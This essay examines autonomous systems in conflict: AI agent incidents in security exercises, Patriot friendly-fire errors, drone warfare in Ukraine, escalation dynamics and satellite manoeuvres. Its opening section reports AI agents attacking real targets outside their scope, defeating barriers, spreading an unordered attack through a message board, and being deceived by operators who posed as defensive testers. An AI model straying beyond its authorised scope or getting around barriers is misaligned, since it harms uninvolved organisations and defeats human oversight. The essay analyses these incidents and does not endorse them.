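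This explanation does not require the agent to be hostile, though an agent that takes an organisation's data does about as much harm either way. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

The explanations can all be partly right. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That seems fair for the way the runs began, but less so for Opus 4.7's decision to continue. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went to unacceptable lengths to publish its software, whatever it believed about its environment. Pursuit of the goal explains more of what happened at OpenAI, because the agents there had to defeat barriers that worked against them. The UK institute's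 July case is harder to judge because the institute is unsure how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people.

A controlled experiment could separate the possible causes of an agent straying from its assigned targets. Researchers would run the same agent through the same simulated exercise and change one condition at a time: whether the instructions state the scope, whether a route out exists, and whether the agent can succeed without leaving. If the agent still strayed under clear instructions, and strayed more when the permitted route was blocked, that would suggest it strays to achieve its goal.

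METR wants independent investigators to also examine whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. Investigators also need trustworthy records. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR's team examined were spoofed, so an agent's written reasoning may not establish why it acted.

Anthropic noticed that the newest of its three models behaved best and cautiously suggested that more advanced models may respond more appropriately. But in the UK institute's simulation, the newer OpenAI model attacked outsiders more often. The two results involve different companies, tasks and measures, so neither establishes a trend.

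### What an opponent could add

A military would have reasons to avoid some of these mistakes. It could state the scope precisely and check the network connections before it started. It would probably also remove many commercial safeguards, because they would block its attack. In that respect, tests without safeguards may resemble military use more closely than commercial products.

No opponent was trying to mislead the agents in these tests, yet they still mistook real systems for fictional ones. Opus 4.7 targeted a company partly because of its name. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its software would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because it took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. An opponent could plant false names and other clues, and study which ones work.

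People have already deceived an agent about its targets. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They could write the agent's instructions, which an enemy usually could not. But an enemy controls much of what an agent reads on the enemy's network, and the agent has to decide from that material whether it has found a command post or a clinic.

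A more cautious agent would be safer for civilians but would give the opponent another way to manipulate it. Anthropic wants a model to stop when it recognises that a target is real and outside the exercise. A military agent might similarly stop when it finds signs of a hospital. The enemy could then protect a command computer by filling it with fake medical records. If this happened often, commanders might tell the agent to ignore such signs, which would put real hospitals at greater risk.

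Groups of agents could spread a mistake further. At OpenAI, a shared message board helped hundreds of agents join an attack that nobody had ordered. An enemy who posted one convincing false message on a military equivalent might redirect many agents at once. This inference rests on a single incident and assumes that the agents do not check where a message comes from.

Commanders might also learn of an error too late. Anthropic found its earliest incidents about three months after they happened, even though it had complete transcripts and no enemy was interfering. An agent cut off by jamming could not send transcripts during the fight, and the organisation it had wrongly attacked might not know whom to contact.

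## What happens when autonomous weapons meet on land, at sea and in the air?

Soldiers were acting on computers' misidentification of targets long before AI agents existed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot combines a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and launchers for guided missiles. Its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

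In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. By the US military's definitions, Patriot in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

### The Patriot errors of 2003

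On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 5,500 metres, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found eight contributory factors. One was the set of rules Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The rules were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought much tighter rules, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been better.

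An identification signal from the Tornado would have prevented the mistake. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which automatically answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the full air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning operation without full contact with headquarters.

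The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment and found no negligence by the missile crew, who had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but found fault with the rules themselves. The British explanation seems better, since a silent aircraft is in danger mainly when the computer treats silence as a sign of an enemy missile.

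Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 50 kilometres south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured no Americans, Fox News reported. The battery had been preparing to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi.

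Each side's rules for self-defence could have triggered the other's. A radar lock gave the pilot a reason to fire an anti-radiation missile, and an approaching anti-radiation missile would give a Patriot crew a reason to fire in self-defence. This exchange ended after one shot because the missile disabled the radar.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. To prevent another error after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's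 own seeker searched for the supposed ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, which found that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Their matching reports made all three more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, so the case is weaker evidence about automation than Hawley's version alone may suggest. In both versions, though, several people could see the false track and nobody corrected it in time.

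Matching reports from different sensors are good evidence only when the sensors are unlikely to share a mistake. If two radars each err once in 100 cases, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If the same interference can fool both, they may both be wrong almost once in 100 cases.

Two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired on during the war were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The other nine were ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still considered the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a system that rarely made errors was likely to hit a friendly aircraft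 eventually.

Patriot had misclassified targets in tests before the war, but neither software updates nor crew training fully fixed the problem. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft had been reliably identified in exercises. Hawley traces the errors to years of such decisions and thinks it unfair to put most of the blame on the operators.

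Hawley also doubts that people can supervise such a system well. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that if a crew lacks the training to question the computer, the weapon is in practice fully automated, whatever the operator's formal role. The Army has since added checks before firing and taught crews to query the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short.

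More human control would not have prevented every case of this kind. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). In March 2026 three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait while Iranian drones were reportedly entering its airspace. Early reports pointed to ground defences, but Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles. Officials have not confirmed these later reports.

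### Which parts of the drone war are autonomous

The oldest widely used weapon that hunts other machines by itself is probably the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), the Harpy searches for radar signals and can attack a radar whose exact position was unknown at launch. This method of identifying targets is simple and hard to fool with paint or netting. But the weapon cannot determine from a radar signal who is standing next to the antenna, and the F-16 pilot's shot in Iraq shows that the signal may not be a reliable way to identify whose radar it is.

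Newer weapons use cameras, and their makers are often vague about how much the machine decides. Russia's Lancet carries a small commercial AI computer that helps it track a target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments and manufacturers seldom make clear whether anyone has used such weapons without human oversight. The evidence is better for some functions than for others:

| Function | Example | Status |
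|---|---|---|
| Finding and striking radars | Harpy | Autonomous by design |
| Following a target that a person has approved | Zirka | In use, by the developers' account |
| Tracking a target by camera | Lancet | In use, but the degree of human control is unclear |
| Choosing a target without a person | V2U, Kargu-2 | Reported; the Kargu-2's maker disputes it |

Most fights between drones over Ukraine still involve a human operator. A radar team spots an incoming Russian Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone, and a crew launches an interceptor towards it. Moskalenko (2026) explains in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter* that radar can guide the interceptor to the right area but cannot identify the target. The operator has to find the Shahed through the interceptor's camera, approach it from behind, and ram it or detonate the interceptor nearby. Fog, rain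 or low cloud can make this very difficult.

Ukraine reports high success rates against Russian drones, but the reports do not give separate rates for interceptor drones, let alone autonomous ones. All the figures below come from the Ukrainian side.

| Period in 2026 | Drones | Launched | Stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Jet-powered Shaheds | Over 2,730 | Over 1,500 | About 55% |
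| October | All Shahed types | 6,473 | 4,859 | 75% |
| 29 October to 4 November | Lancet and Molniya, used near the front | 7,947 | 7,225 | 91% |
| 22 to 28 November | Jet-powered Shaheds | 1,126 | 871 | 77% |

UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026) reports the September figures. Its headline mentions only interceptors, but the 55% also includes drones stopped by electronic jamming. The October total in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) includes drones stopped by fighter aircraft, missiles, mobile gun teams, drone operators and jamming. The Lancet and Molniya figures aren't broken down by means either, as Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) notes. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones,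 General Staff says* reports that fighter jets play a significant role against the faster drones.

The overall interception rate can also mislead, because it depends on which drones Russia launches. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports a rise from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026. By the last week of November, the rate had fallen to about 83%, according to *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* (UA.News). Ukraine still stopped 91% of the slower drones and decoys that week, and it had improved against jet drones since September. The overall rate fell because jet drones, which are harder to stop, now made up nearly 60% of the launches. They also accounted for 255 of the roughly 325 drones that Ukraine failed to stop, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych,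 2026).

Russia's claims deserve at least as much caution. For example, Russia claims that a Z-61 reconnaissance drone dodged sixteen Ukrainian interceptors. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) concludes that the video offered as proof probably combines recordings of several drones. Most clips end just as the interceptor reaches its target, so some may show Ukrainian hits.

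Machines fight on land and at sea too, but in the best-known cases people control them remotely and choose the targets. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry. Later that month, Ukraine's military intelligence said that one of its naval drones had shot down a Russian helicopter with a missile.

### Why jamming gives the machine more to decide

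A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, and both armies jam such links heavily. If the link fails in the last few hundred metres, the drone usually misses. One remedy is to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, since radio signals cannot jam the cable. The cable keeps the operator in control, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag.

Terminal guidance is the other common remedy. The operator selects a target while the link still works, and software then steers the drone to it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to about 1.3. Bondar's figures come from people who develop and use the drones, not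 from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would give commanders a strong reason to adopt the software.

The success rate measures whether the drone hit what the operator selected. It does not measure whether the operator chose the right target, or whether the software was still following the same vehicle when the drone struck. An operator with a working link can call off the attack if a child walks into view. After the link fails, the drone can call it off only if its software recognises the child and is programmed to stop.

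High-speed interceptors have a similar weakness, because many depend on Starshield, an American military satellite service. According to Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*, the Institute for the Study of War found that Ukraine's interception rate against jet drones fell from 77% to about 74% while the service was disrupted between 14 and 24 October. Ukraine's own figure for all of October was 66%, so the two counts probably use different methods. The drop during the disruption was small, perhaps because fighter jets and guns did not need the satellite link. Still, it gives Ukraine a reason to put more of the guidance on board the interceptors. The maker of one new interceptor, the F-Jet 80, plans to add AI guidance.

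### How an opponent creates false identifications

The software that takes over may have been trained on pictures that look little like the battlefield. In 2021 an American general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental Air Force program trained to recognise a missile from one angle. When testers showed it several missiles from another angle, it was right about 25% of the time, although it estimated its accuracy at 90%. If the link works, software can refer low-confidence decisions to a person, but it will not refer errors made with high confidence.

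Opponents deliberately create unfamiliar conditions, including altered images that fool a trained model. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) warn that armies may make this easier by building weapons on publicly available models, which an enemy can download and study for weaknesses. Retraining such a model for military use changes only a small part of it, so many of the weaknesses would remain.

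Disguising soldiers endangers civilians indirectly, through the opponent's response. If an army covers its trucks with farm equipment, its opponent's drones will overlook them until someone loosens the target check to include trucks that look agricultural. Real farm trucks will then qualify as targets too, and they usually far outnumber the disguised ones. Patriot's rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles had the same defect. The programmers made the rules broad to avoid missing any enemy missile, so a friendly aircraft's descent also matched them.

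Russia sends cheap Parody decoy drones along with its attack drones to draw fire, and a defender who hits one has mostly wasted an interceptor. A decoy on the ground can be far more dangerous to civilians. A fake radar in a residential street might attract a weapon like the Harpy. The weapon would have correctly detected a radar signal but still hit a place with no military value. An army that put the decoy there to draw fire would share the blame.

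Using autonomous drones against other drones is among the safer uses of autonomy for bystanders, because an attack drone in flight has no one on board and few civilian objects fly the same way. Wreckage still falls on whatever is below, and airliners or rescue helicopters may share the sky. The risk to bystanders is much greater when the same tracking software is used to target vehicles and people on the ground.

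### AI pilots

Speed is another reason decisions move to the machine, even when the link works. In August 2020, DARPA, the agency behind the Cyber Grand Challenge, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had written programs to fly simulated F-16s in close combat with guns. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five fights.

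The score is weak evidence of how the program would perform in real combat. The program was given its opponent's exact position, which it would have to estimate from imperfect sensors in a real aircraft. It often attacked head-on at very close range, which safety rules forbid in training flights. It also did not have to avoid missiles, identify other aircraft or consider whether its target was a civilian.

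DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. The safety pilots on board the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. The flights are evidence that the software can fly safely near another aircraft, but DARPA did not announce who won, so they are not evidence that it fights better than a person.

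Tests since then have moved to longer ranges. In 2025 a program from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in simulated missile combat, once against a real Gripen with a pilot. The program manoeuvred the aircraft and advised the pilot on board when to fire. At the end of that year, Turkey's Kızılelma and Australia's MQ-28, both uncrewed jets, each destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Target drones do not fight back, and none of these tests pitted two armed, AI-flown aircraft against each other.

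Feldman and colleagues predict that if such systems work well, people will first move from controlling the machine to supervising it, and later to having little more than an off switch. Patriot's history partly supports this. As missiles became faster, its operators gradually moved from controlling the weapon to supervising it, without any single decision to make that change. But this outcome is not inevitable. The Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire after the second shootdown, and Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

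### When each side reacts to the other

Two machines can also create a problem together that neither would create alone. Suppose that one side always answers its opponent's last move at a times its strength, and the opponent answers at b times. After n complete rounds:

activity = starting activity × (a × b)^n

If a × b is below 1, the exchange dies out. At exactly 1 it continues at the same level, and above 1 it grows without limit.

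In 2011 two online booksellers demonstrated this with a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, noticed that both sellers were updating their prices automatically about once a day. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.27059 times the first seller's, perhaps because it did not own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day.

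On 8 April the more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95. Ten days of growth at that rate multiplies a price by about 10.8, which gives $23.7 million, and the actual price on 18 April was $23,698,655.93. The next day someone apparently noticed, and the first seller's price fell to $106.23.

The cheaper seller's program always set its price slightly below its rival's, but prices kept rising. To stop the rise, it would have had to multiply the rival's price by less than 1/1.27059, or about 0.79. In a military confrontation, a side that responds to every move with a slightly weaker one may therefore still be part of an escalation. How much weaker its responses need to be depends on how strongly the opponent responds in turn, which it may not know.

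Mistakes raise the factors a and b. Suppose both sides intend to respond exactly in kind, so that both factors are 1, but each side's sensors overestimate the other's last move by 10%. The effective product is 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21, and activity doubles in just under four rounds. An error like the false missile track in Iraq would be worse, because it can start an exchange when the opponent has done nothing.

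The factors determine whether activity grows, and the length of a round determines how long people have to notice. At the booksellers' rate, activity rises tenfold in about ten rounds. That took ten days with daily updates, but it would take ten seconds with one-second rounds in which each side responded twice as fast as a person can read a warning.

The model leaves out a lot, including missile shortages and commanders' ability to set a maximum response or ignore small incidents. Real responses also come in steps, such as tracking a ship, warning it and firing on it, which do not fit on one scale. The model is most useful for explaining why testing one side's weapon alone is not enough, since a × b depends on both sides' weapons.

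### The argument about flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, calls a runaway exchange between armed forces a "flash war". In *Army of None* (2018), he compares it with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the main American share index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within little more than half an hour, while automatic trading programs reacted to one another. A five-second halt in one important futures market helped stop the fall.

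Scharre argues that armed forces, like traders, are under pressure to act faster than their rivals. They keep their software secret, so neither side can test its weapons against the other's real ones, and the first full test may come in a crisis. If the weapons' interaction leads to mistaken strikes within seconds, people will find out only after the damage is done. No authority can halt both sides the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

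The Patriot cases support the last step. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force could stop further launches because every battery was on its own side, but nobody could have given Iraq the same order. The cases also show how a self-defence rule can start an exchange that nobody wanted.

The comparison with the stock market is weaker on speed. A trading program can place thousands of orders in a second at almost no cost, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and an army has to load the next missile. Over Ukraine, an interception usually takes minutes, and the two sides are already at war. Flash war is most plausible in a crisis where armed systems are within range of each other, such as ships and aircraft in a disputed sea. Even there, these systems might destroy a ship or two in the first few seconds without committing either government to war. Leaders would still decide whether to continue,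 though under great pressure and perhaps with little idea of how the fighting began.

No flash war has happened, so researchers use games to study how one might unfold. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a game run by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players acted out a fictional future crisis in East Asia between China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other. Both sides had many autonomous systems, and players could choose how much freedom to give them.

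The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. Crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, plausibly because an attack on them would kill people and make retaliation more likely. Wong and colleagues reasoned that the risk is greatest when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. They considered it safer for people to decide and machines to be in the line of fire, since a commander can accept the loss of a drone and wait.

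This evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from one game in which the researchers invented the scenario and the weapons, and the players risked nothing. RAND had no matching game without autonomous systems, so it cannot say how far the same players would have escalated without them. Repeating the scenario with many groups, and varying only the weapons' speed and freedom to fire, would be a much stronger test.

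In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, separates how fast a weapon operates from how much control people give up. He argues that speed is most destabilising when leaders believe that whoever strikes first will win before the other side can respond. They then have a reason to attack early in a crisis, or to let machines respond without waiting for orders, and either choice gives the opponent more reason to fear an attack.

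Speed is less dangerous when a country can survive a first attack and still respond, because its leaders do not have to act immediately. Fast defences may even help. A ship's gun that automatically destroys an incoming missile can save the crew and spare the government a decision about retaliation. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with broadly similar defensive weapons, and these weapons have not started a war. Horowitz also expects armed forces to be wary of weapons they cannot control, since a commander gains little from one that might attack the wrong side.

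That caution helps only if the opponent knows about it. Radar and satellites can show how many drones are on an airfield, but not whether their software waits for a person's approval, and an operator can change that setting quickly. Horowitz argues that governments may therefore assume the worst about a rival's weapons and speed up their own. The difficulty of checking also hampers treaty talks on autonomous weapons. In the reaction model, a country could lower its own factor but have no convincing way to prove this to its opponent.

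## What happens when autonomous spacecraft confront each other in orbit?

Nobody has publicly documented a fight between autonomous spacecraft, so the evidence comes from manoeuvres, accidents, simulations and attacks on ground equipment. In *The Counterspace Surge*, Samson and Brett (2026) summarise a survey of anti-satellite weapons in 13 countries by the Secure World Foundation, an American space security research organisation. They report that countries at war have so far used only non-destructive methods against space systems, such as jamming and cyberattacks.

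### Why satellites need autonomy

Signal delay is a weaker reason for autonomy than it may seem. A radio signal takes about an eighth of a second to reach geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator. In low Earth orbit, below about 2,000 kilometres, the delay is a few thousandths of a second.

Gaps in contact matter more. A satellite in low orbit circles Earth in about 95 minutes and is in view of any one ground station for roughly ten of them. Operators can fill the gaps with more stations or relay satellites, but an enemy can jam these links. In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) warn that a weapon aimed at a satellite in low orbit may leave only minutes to respond. A satellite that waits for orders from the ground could then be lost.

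The number of satellites is another reason. SpaceX runs thousands of Starlink internet satellites, and Wang (2025) argues in *Space AI* that people often cannot supervise such large groups continuously.

Radiation also limits autonomy in space. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega point out that the powerful chips sophisticated AI needs do not yet tolerate radiation well enough to work reliably in orbit. An autonomous spacecraft may therefore run much simpler software than an AI agent on Earth.

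### The satellites that were "dogfighting"

In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, then the second-highest officer in the US Space Force, said that commercial trackers had watched five objects manoeuvre around each other "in synchrony and in control". He called this "dogfighting in space", Defense One (2025) reported. A Space Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the objects were Chinese satellites, three of them Shiyan-24Cs and two from the Shijian-6 series.

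The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) gives a timeline based largely on Space Force data. From mid-March to the end of April 2024, the five satellites sometimes came within a kilometre of each other. Two of the Shiyan satellites made three more such approaches in September. In December, one of them came within tens of metres of a Shijian satellite five times, at a relative speed of less than 10 centimetres per second. The five then stayed more than 100 kilometres apart.

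"Dogfighting" is a misleading word, because all five satellites belonged to one country and none was trying to escape. The manoeuvres show precise control, but public sources do not establish whether onboard software or ground controllers were responsible. Several approaches lasted days, which would have given controllers time to plan each step. Guetlein presented the manoeuvres as a reason to fund the Space Force, so he had an interest in describing them dramatically.

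### Why intent is hard to read

A satellite that inspects, refuels, repairs or attacks another must first get close to it. The foundation found no proof that China is developing these techniques as weapons rather than for intelligence or other purposes, and no sign that a Chinese satellite had destroyed another in orbit. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, updated in July 2026, emphasises that China's "inspection and repair" craft could also serve as weapons. Both statements can be true, as these examples suggest:

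| Date | Spacecraft | Closest distance | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | China's SJ-12 and SJ-06F | Probably touched | Unknown |
| July 2018 | China's SJ-17 and Chinasat 1C | 1.5 km | Inspecting a faulty satellite |
| 2022 | China's SJ-21 and a dead navigation satellite | Contact | Towing it out of the way |
| December 2024 | China's Shiyan-24C 03 and Shijian-6 05A | Tens of metres | Unknown |

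A craft that can tow a dead satellite out of its orbit could presumably do the same to a working one. At 10 centimetres per second, it would cross the last 30 metres in five minutes. A defender that waits for proof that the craft is hostile may therefore have little time to act, but acting earlier risks attacking a craft that only came to inspect.

Approaches to another country's satellites are more provocative. The Space Force reports that in May 2026 Russia used a lot of fuel to move four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that supplies Ukraine with images. It also believes Russia has put several prototype anti-satellite weapons into low orbit since 2017. The Space Force fact sheet covers only China and Russia, but Samson and Brett note that US surveillance satellites also closely approached three Chinese ones.

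France, Germany, India and Japan have shown interest in "bodyguard" satellites, which would protect valuable satellites from approaching spacecraft like these. If two rivals both had bodyguards, each might treat the other's as an intruder. Automatic responses could then set off the kind of runaway reaction that analysts of drones and warships worry about.

An accident in 2005 is the clearest evidence of what can go wrong when a spacecraft approaches another autonomously. NASA sent a craft called DART to meet an old American communications satellite. DART's navigation data were wrong, and it bumped into the satellite at about 1.5 metres per second while its software calculated that it was some 130 metres away and retreating. The collision-avoidance system used the same data, so it did not prevent the collision. Controllers could not intervene, because DART could not receive commands.

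DART had a cooperative target and no opponent. An enemy satellite could change course or interfere with an approaching craft's sensors, and the craft might make a similar mistake at a higher speed.

### When both satellites move out of the way

Machines can also endanger each other when no one intends harm. On 2 September 2019, the European Space Agency (ESA) raised Aeolus, a satellite that measured winds, by 350 metres to avoid a Starlink satellite, and the two passed safely. Five days earlier, ESA and SpaceX had agreed by email that neither needed to act, because the estimated chance of a collision was about 1 in 50,000. The estimate then rose above 1 in 1,000, more than ten times the level at which operators usually move. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its operator from seeing the later messages.

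This case was mainly a failure of communication, though it is often described as a clash between a person and an automated system. ESA argued afterwards that emails between operators would become impractical once there were many more satellites, and that collision avoidance needed more automation.

Starlink satellites now avoid collisions largely by themselves. SpaceX reported about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres to the US communications regulator for the six months to the end of May 2025, or nearly 800 a day. Most of these did not prevent a crash, because SpaceX moves a satellite when the estimated risk of collision exceeds about 3 in 10 million, a threshold some 300 times lower than the usual 1 in 10,000.

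Automation creates a new problem when both satellites can move. Suppose that two are heading for exactly the same point, and that each can raise or lower its path by 350 metres:

- If only one moves, they miss each other by 350 metres.
- If one goes up and the other goes down, they miss by 700 metres.
- If both go up or both go down, they collide.

If two satellites on a collision course each moved up or down at random, they would still collide half the time, and if both ran a program that always moved up, they would collide every time. Real software works from predicted paths, so the satellite predicted to be higher can move up and the other can move down. But this is reliable only if both use the same prediction, and any unannounced manoeuvre makes the other side's prediction wrong.

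The simplest remedy is to agree beforehand which spacecraft moves. Under a March 2021 agreement, Starlink satellites give way to NASA's spacecraft, which hold their course so that the two do not maneuver into each other.

Rivals find it harder to coordinate to avoid collisions. China complained to the United Nations that it had to move its crewed space station away from Starlink satellites in July and October 2021. It said the satellite in the October encounter was manoeuvring continuously and its strategy was unknown. The United States replied that neither encounter had met its threshold for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no attempt by China to make contact. Neither government accused the other of an attack, but they disagreed about whether there had been any danger.

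An enemy could exploit automatic avoidance by repeatedly bringing a satellite close to make the other side use up fuel, or by feeding the other side false tracking data. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega describe a hypothetical satellite whose AI system miscalculates the path of some debris, dodges unnecessarily and hits a working satellite. They add that an attacker could cause the same result by tampering with the data. Such an attack would use one operator's safety system to damage a third party's satellite, though none is publicly known.

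### A simulated chase

Researchers have used games to study pursuit in orbit. *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (2024), by Rodriguez-Fernandez, Carrasco and colleagues, describes an entry in a competition that used the video game Kerbal Space Program as its simulator. An AI language model had to steer one spacecraft towards another. It received the position and velocity of both craft as text and replied with the direction to fire the engines. The researchers gave the model worked examples and trained it further on records of the game, and it finished second.

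The game was simplified in several ways that favoured the pursuer. The model always had exact information about its opponent, whereas a real spacecraft has to rely on estimates from imperfect sensors. The evading craft followed rules written by the organisers and did not learn, so only the pursuer could adapt. There were also no other satellites to avoid. The result suggests that a general-purpose model can handle a simple chase, but it provides little evidence about how two learning opponents would behave.

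Fuel would probably matter more in a real chase than in a short game. Most satellites cannot refuel, so an evader might win by making its pursuer waste fuel. Satellites may be gaining the ability to refuel, however. Samson and Brett report that two Chinese satellites docked in the second half of 2025 and are thought to have transferred fuel. China has not commented, but such a transfer would be the first at that altitude.

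### Debris cannot be recalled

If a weapon breaks up a satellite, the fragments spread around the planet and can hit anyone's spacecraft. Nothing checks what they are about to hit, and no command can stop them. Two tests show how long this danger can last. In each, a country used a ground-launched missile to destroy one of its own old satellites.

| | China, January 2007 | Russia, November 2021 |
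|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 865 km | About 480 km |
| Trackable fragments | 3,536 | About 1,500 |
| Time in orbit | Decades | Several years for most |

The Chinese count comes from the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), and the Russian one from the Space Force. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025), most of the Russian fragments fell back within several years because the test took place at a relatively low altitude. The air there is extremely thin but still slows objects down. Choosing a low target is therefore somewhat like giving a computer worm an expiry date, because it shortens the danger, although the attacker cannot end it early.

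Debris that stays in orbit for only a few years can still be dangerous. After the Russian test, the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their spacecraft. The Space Force says the test also endangered the crew of China's station.

According to NASA, the Chinese test and an accidental 2009 collision between two satellites together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 kilometres. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued fragments from anti-satellite tests by four countries, of which 2,773 (40%) are still in orbit. The 2025 edition put the number in orbit at 2,920, so it fell by only about 5% in a year.

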